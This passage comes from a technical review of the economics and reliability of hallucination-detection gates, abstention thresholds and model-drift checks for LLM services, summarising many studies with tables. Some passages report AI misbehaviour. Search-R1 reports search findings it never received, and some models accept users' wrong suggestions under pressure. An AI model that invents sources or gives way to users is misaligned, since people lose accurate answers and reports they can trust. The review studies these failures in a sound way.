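These costs change which requests are worth checking. Using the same values of $9 per wrong answer and $1 per right one, a check that catches 70% of errors and blocks 10% of right answers is worthwhile if the chance of error, q, satisfies

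0.7 × 9 × q > 0.1 × (1 − q) + k

where k is the cost of computing and delay in dollars. Pricing a minute of delay at $1, as Zellinger and Thomson suggest for a hospital's note-taking system, gives these thresholds:

| Costs included | Check if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| Right answers withheld | 1.6% |
| Also 4 cents of computing | 2.2% |
| Also 4.6 seconds of delay | 3.4% |

By the time the gate decides whether to release the answer, the check has already been paid for, so its price no longer matters. What matters is what happens to a blocked request. If this has a net value of V dollars, the earlier formula gives a release threshold of (9 + V) / 10:

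| After blocking | V | Release if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, at no further cost | 0 | 0.90 |
| Refuse, causing a $0.50 support call | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Employee answers for $0.60 | +0.30 | 0.93 |
| Employee must answer, for $2 | −1.10 | 0.79 |

The gate should therefore be stricter when review is cheap and looser when it is expensive and compulsory. A company that is free to refuse should not pay $2 for a review with an expected value of only $0.90.

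*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes cascades in which the small model can decline a request before it reaches the large model. This can save money and time because the two models' confidence scores often rise and fall together. For a developer who has an error target instead of a price, *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the cheapest escalation threshold is the lowest one that meets the target.

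Sometimes it is cheapest to use the stronger model for everything. On hard mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that sending every question to Qwen3 235B generally beat a cascade when an error cost more than $0.10 and delay cost nothing. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at judging its own answers. That cascade did better than Qwen3 235B alone in most of the scenarios they tried, including some where an error cost $10,000.

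### Break-even against fine-tuning

A gate also has fixed costs. If labelling an answer takes three minutes and labour costs $40 an hour, labelling 500 calibration answers costs $1,000. At that rate, the 15,090 labelled answers behind the Grounding Probes would cost about $30,000, although Rathmayr and colleagues used a public dataset. The developer must pay for some of this work again whenever a new model or prompt requires recalibration.

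Let F be the fixed cost of fine-tuning and W the fixed cost of the wrapper. If they add f and w to the cost of each request, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = (F − W) / (w − f) requests

provided that w is greater than f. Suppose fine-tuning costs $5,000, including data and tests, and adds nothing per request. The wrapper costs $1,000 to set up, and routed checking adds 0.81 units, or $0.0081, per request. Then

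N = 4,000 / 0.0081 ≈ 494,000 requests

At 2,000 requests a day, fine-tuning takes about eight months to pay for itself. A developer who replaces the model every six months would have to fine-tune again before recovering the cost. If the wrapper instead took five extra samples on every request, at $0.05, fine-tuning would pay for itself after 80,000 requests, or 40 days.

The calculation assumes that both methods prevent the same amount of harm. If the wrapper prevents one more $9 error per 1,000 requests than fine-tuning does, it saves an extra $0.009 per request. That exceeds its running cost of $0.0081, so fine-tuning would never become the less expensive option overall.

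The sampling and checking in reward-based fine-tuning belong in F, because they stop when training ends. In *BALTO* (2026), computing the rewards took about 32% of each training step.

Other one-time work can make every later request longer. In Shim and colleagues' tests, EvoPrompt, which searches for a better general instruction, needed 172 model calls and about ten minutes. The instruction it found added 4,180 tokens to every request. By contrast, *Grounded Continuation* (2026) estimates that after about 16 questions, its conversation checker has saved as many tokens as its set-up used, compared with rereading the whole conversation for each question.

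### The cost of retrieval

Retrieval has both kinds of cost. Someone has to build an index of the documents and keep it current, and each request needs a search and a longer prompt. A developer can add the cost of the index to F and the cost of the search to f in the same formula. In the opening example, adding 2,000 tokens of documents costs about a quarter as much as Chain-of-Verification and takes less time.

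Retrieval can also make checking cheaper when the alternative is to read a whole document. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in reviews of scientific papers, used about 2,200 tokens per claim with retrieved passages and 21,000 with the full paper. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini also scored higher with the passages (0.904) than with the full paper (0.866).

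## Whether the gains persist across prompts, models and deployments

The break-even calculations so far assume that a gate will block the same shares of wrong and right answers after release as it did in tests. Those shares can change if the prompts, model or questions differ from the ones tested.

### Errors that survive a change of prompt

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer each time the prompt is varied, or its answer may change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, show both with an exam question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B chose different drugs, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark counts both as the same error, but a gate that compares answers across versions of the prompt can catch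 only the inconsistent one.

They separate the two kinds of error in three steps:

1. Give the model each question in 10 to 50 versions. Depending on the benchmark, the versions change the worked examples in the prompt, shuffle the answer options or paraphrase the question.
2. Calculate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer.
3. If self-consistency is at least 0.8, class the answer as stable, either a stable fact or a persistent error. If it is lower, class the question as random, even if the model answers the standard prompt correctly.

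Suppose 18 of 20 versions get one answer and two get another. Self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the answer is stable. With a split of 17 to 3, it falls to about 0.75 and the question is random.

Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for changes in individual answers that overall accuracy hides. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least one version changes the answer. They tested 16 open-weight models on eight benchmarks, including Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions. These are some of the results:

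| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 1.0 points | 21.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 0.8 points | 17.1% |

On Med-HALT, shuffling the answer options changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answers to 60.5% of the questions, but its accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed about half as many answers. A gate based on paraphrase stability could therefore behave very differently on two models with similar leaderboard scores.

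Whether errors persist also depends on the kind of question. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were persistent, while far more of those on Med-HALT were random. Some of this difference may come from the method, since Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT but only reordered six worked examples on TruthfulQA. They paraphrased questions on just one of their three main benchmarks and did not check that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The newest models they tested were from the Llama 3 family and chose from fixed options, so the percentages may not apply to current models writing free text.

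Ganesh and colleagues also tested four detection scores, including one based on asking the model whether its statement is correct. On three benchmarks, they compared each score's average for right and wrong answers, then for stable and random ones. The difference between stable and random answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 tests, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six. Their conclusion that detectors find consistency and not correctness is therefore too strong in general, though it fits TruthfulQA, where none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

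### Why retrieval added inconsistency

In a further experiment, Ganesh and colleagues gave the models Wikipedia passages from a keyword search and asked each question in ten paraphrases. With retrieval, the models answered more questions correctly under every wording. But many persistent errors became random rather than being corrected, and a smaller number of random errors became persistent.

To find the cause, they measured how often a paraphrase changed which document the search returned. Paraphrases did so much more often on the random questions. In the port example, the search might return the current staff page for "Who is the director now?" and the 2023 report for "Who heads the port authority?"

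A persistent error that becomes random is a partial improvement for a gate, because comparing answers can now reveal it. But the stability score now depends on the search as well as the model, so a threshold chosen before the developer added retrieval may no longer be suitable. Rewriting every question in a standard form before searching might reduce the variation, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test this.

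### Moving a detector to another model

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested whether one score could detect unsupported answers from six models. The method turns the question, each retrieved passage and each sentence of the answer into an embedding, and links two items if their similarity is at least 0.4. An answer scores high if its sentences link to many passages and low if they link to none.

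The test used 5,767 answers from RAGTruth. The gap in the table is the average score of supported answers minus the average score of hallucinated ones, so it should be positive.

| Model | Share of answers with a hallucination | Gap, cut-off 0.4 | Gap, cut-off 0.5 | Gap, cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 |
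| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 |

At the main cut-off of 0.4, the score was related to hallucination in the expected direction for the Llama-2 models and in the opposite direction for the other three. Shen explains that Llama-2's hallucinations tend to use different vocabulary from the passages, while GPT-4's tend to use similar vocabulary. For example, one GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got the maximum score of 1, although it included an unsupported step.

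The split between models is less firm than it looks, because it appears in full only at a cut-off of 0.4, and by 0.6 the gap is positive for every model. The test set also contained only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5. Even for the Llama-2 models, the score detected hallucinations poorly, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54. The results are still good evidence that the same similarity cut-off can have opposite effects on different models. A developer who changes the model should therefore first check that the score still separates hallucinated from correct answers in the expected direction.

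A detector that runs during generation can also fail to transfer between deployments. In Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026), Leon Beccard describes a system from his master's thesis that uses a 68-million-parameter detector to check candidate tokens against the supplied text before the model picks one. The system lowers the scores of candidates that the detector flags as creating an unsupported claim. The system needs control over token selection, so it doesn't work through a text-only interface.

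| Model | Unsupported spans before | After | Change | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |

Only the Llama-2 result was statistically significant. Beccard attributes this to tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens. He trained the detector on text split by Llama 3.1's tokeniser, and reports that only Llama-2's token boundaries matched those of Llama 3.1.

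That explanation is plausible but unproven. The Llama-2 run called the detector at every step, while the other two skipped steps where the model was confident, so the amount of checking could explain the difference. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also have different tokenisers, with vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Running the detector at every step on all three models would help settle the question. The counts come from a related detector, which may miss some of the same cases.

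A much simpler part of the system worked on all three models. It blocks any number in digits that does not appear in the source. This cut unsupported numbers written in digits by 65% to 86% and added 5% to 9% to the running time. The rule needs no training, so it does not have to be retrained when the model changes. But it also blocks correct calculations, such as a percentage change that the source does not state.

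The wider evidence on whether trained detectors transfer between models is mixed. *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one model typically fail on another. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical answers. It worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *HalluPeer* (2026), detectors of false statements in scientific peer reviews lost almost no accuracy when a different model had written the errors, but this was an easier test because every model followed the same list of error types. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also claims strong generalisation for a detector that matches names and numbers in an answer to retrieved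 passages. Detectors that read only the answer and its source can probably transfer, but a developer has to test each detector with each model.

### Moving a threshold to new topics

A threshold works reliably when new questions resemble the ones used to set it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split a test set at random, set the threshold on one half and applied it to the other. The abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Because random halves are exchangeable, this result shows that a threshold is easy to set, but not that it will suit later users.

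*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules on models that choose between options, in nine settings that differed from the calibration data. Each rule had a target selective risk of 10%. Average risk was 5% to 6%, but 4 to 6 of 27 individual tests exceeded the target, depending on the rule and model. The rules seem to have allowed a 10% chance of failure, or about three tests, so the excess is modest. The paper suggests that one confidence threshold does not suit tasks with different numbers of options. The top option's probability is at least 50% with two options but can be as low as 10% with ten.

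Changing the topic can also change how common errors are. *HalluScan* applied thresholds from one topic to another, including a scientific set where 186 of 200 answers were hallucinated and a common-sense set where 5 of 200 were. Thresholds from topics with many errors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar topics but 0.06 on the common-sense set. A gate that flagged every answer in the common-sense set would score about the same, with 2.5% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.05.

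When errors are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. *HalluPeer* tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained a hallucination. The best detector, trained only on artificial errors, found all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252, so only about 7% of its warnings were correct. An editor might accept this as a list of reviews to reread, but a gate that blocked every flagged review would be much too strict.

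### What happens when the model improves

Replacing the model with a better one also makes errors rarer. The table shows the effect of the gate from the earlier examples, which blocks 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, on 1,000 answers from models of different quality. If each right answer scores 1 point, the gate is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is above the value in the last column.

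| Wrong answers before the gate | Wrong blocked | Right blocked | Right / wrong answers given | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 630 / 90 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 810 / 30 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 855 / 15 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 891 / 3 | 14.1 |

With the model that gets 50 questions wrong, the gate still cuts selective risk from 5% to 1.7%. However, it lowers the score from 900 points to 840 at a penalty of 1, and raises it from 500 to 720 at a penalty of 9.

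Upgrading the model also helps more than adding the gate did. The weaker model with the gate gives 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones, while the better model without it gives 950 right and 50 wrong. If a study tests a gate only on an old model, its readers may therefore be able to get the benefit it measures by upgrading instead.

These figures assume that the blocking rates stay the same, but a better model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. If the gate blocked only 15 of the 50 wrong answers (30%), it would still discard 95 right answers. The penalty would then have to be above 6.3.

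### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a search engine, several times before it answers, so a developer can put a gate on the tool instead of the final answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested a gate that replaces poor search results with a short message that no reliable results exist. They removed the relevant passages from a Wikipedia index, so the search could no longer supply the answer to 557 questions.

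The table shows how often each agent abstained, averaged over two datasets. In the last column, a perfect detector triggered the message on every search for an unanswerable question.

| Agent | Ordinary search | Instruction to abstain without evidence | Search tool refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
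| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% |

The gate worked extremely well on the Qwen models and hardly at all on the two newest Claude models, which usually answered from memory. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, often reported findings it had never received. Adding a suggestion to answer "unknown" to the message raised Haiku's abstention rate from 57% to 81%.

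Ignoring the refusal was not always a mistake. On one dataset, Opus 5.5 answered 46% of these questions correctly from memory and 46% wrongly, so a gate that forced it to abstain would have removed as many right answers as wrong ones. The instruction to abstain did worse, cutting right answers from 41.6% to 22.2% of questions but wrong answers only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Those abstentions are correct if the developer wants answers only from the documents. But if the developer wants true answers, the instruction did more harm than good unless the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about 8 times the credit for a right one.

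Results with the perfect detector also overstate what developers can achieve now. A realistic detector, with its threshold set to allow false refusals on at most 5% of answerable calibration questions, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate only to 26%. With Haiku, the same threshold caused false refusals on 12% to 14% of answerable questions. The tool had more chances to refuse wrongly with Haiku, which searched four to six times per question, while Qwen3-8B usually searched once. Haiku's accuracy hardly changed, probably because it could search again after a false refusal. Developers should therefore set the threshold for agents using whole tasks rather than single searches.

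### Long conversations and insistent users

Most tests use one question at a time, but users often continue the conversation and suggest answers. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. Each model first chose between a target answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, the researchers suggested another wrong option and asked the model whether it would switch. The target was the right answer or, when the researchers had removed it, "none of the above", which counted as abstaining.

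The table shows how often two models kept the target to the end:

| Questions | GPT-5.2, right answer | GPT-5.2, abstention | GPT-4o, right answer | GPT-4o, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.8% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| MedMCQA | 81.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 30.0% |
| Real cases from medical journals | 76.2% | 49.0% | 52.5% | 19.2% |

Both models kept right answers much more often than they kept abstentions. Guo and colleagues report that abstention on MedQA fell by an average of 32.4 points compared with asking everything at once. That figure is doubtful, because their published single-question abstention rates are identical to the accuracy rates for all 17 models.

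After abstaining, some models accepted a user's suggestion whether or not it was right. On the journal cases, Qwen3 32B accepted correct and wrong suggestions equally often, 47% of the time. GPT-5.2 did much better, accepting 93% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones. A wrapper that checks only the first reply would miss cases in which a model abstains and later accepts a user's guess.

Earlier questions can also affect abstention when the user isn't pressuring the model. Xie and colleagues kept the last question of a conversation the same and varied up to eight turns before it. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often when the earlier questions were answerable, but its abstention rate stayed fairly stable when they were unanswerable.

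Models sometimes abstain more often when a user insists on a claim. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents whose search results did not settle the question. With an insistent user, abstention rose by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. The increases may come from the user's request to confirm the claim rather than from pressure, because a reply that the model could not confirm it counted as an abstention. A confident claim in an earlier assistant reply lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 points. A developer who expects persistent users should test with realistic conversations, because the direction of the effect depends on the wording and the model.

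### Models that change without notice

A developer's model can also change without the developer choosing to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model's weights, safety rules or infrastructure without changing its name or address. It cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers use.

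Independent measurements suggest that such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used hourly requests to 189 services from ten providers, over more than four months, to look for shifts in the log probabilities of a single token. It describes undisclosed changes as pervasive. At one provider, it reports nine changes across 14 services, or about 2.2 per service per year. Monitoring a service this way costs an estimated $0.14 a year, but the service must return log probabilities. A shift in log probabilities doesn't show whether the model now hallucinates more or whether a gate's threshold is still suitable.

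*RADE* (2026) proposes a check that needs only text. The developer keeps a fixed set of requests, runs it through the old and new versions, and calculates the share whose outcome changes between answering, abstaining and escalating. If the outcome changes for 40 of 500 requests, the drift is 8%. The developer then inspects those 40, since some changes may be improvements. The check would not detect an answer that changes from "Lind" to "Ortiz", because both count as answering, so the developer also has to grade the answers.

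Some of the 8% may be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that two runs of an unchanged model can give different results, and that the AI judge also makes mistakes. If running the old version twice changes 35 of the 500 outcomes, the 8% is little evidence that the model was updated.

### A sound test of a gate

None of these studies compares a live service before and after someone added a gate. The tracking study is independent and covers real services, but it measures changes in models. The peer reviews in *HalluPeer* are real, but the researchers ran the detectors on them afterwards. The strongest evidence would come from a trial run by someone other than the vendor, in which a random share of live requests goes through the gate and people grade answers from both groups. Before that, a developer can run a test with these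 steps:

1. **Freeze the gate.** Fix the prompt, model version, score, threshold and grading rule before looking at any test answers.
2. **Use later data.** Collect requests that arrived after calibration, including long conversations and tool use if the service has them.
3. **Vary the wording.** Ask each question in at least five ways, and report the worst result as well as the average.
4. **Try several model families.** Run the gate with its old threshold, then again after recalibration. If only the recalibrated version works, the score transfers but the threshold does not.
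5. **Report coverage.** Count right and wrong answers, both given and withheld, and compare them with no gate and with random blocking at the same coverage.
6. **Use more than one judge.** Have people grade a sample too, because AI judges can disagree widely, as they did about repaired drafts.

The test also has to be large enough. A system that makes no errors in 50 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 6%, because a system with that rate would make none about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error.

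For selective risk, only released answers count as trials. Hintsanen's combined system made no errors on 50 items with GPT-4o, but it answered only nine of them, so its selective risk could be as high as 28%. Asking 50 questions in five ways still gives only 50 independent trials. Small samples can also produce spurious effects. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), an apparent effect among 250 questions disappeared when the researchers tested 700.
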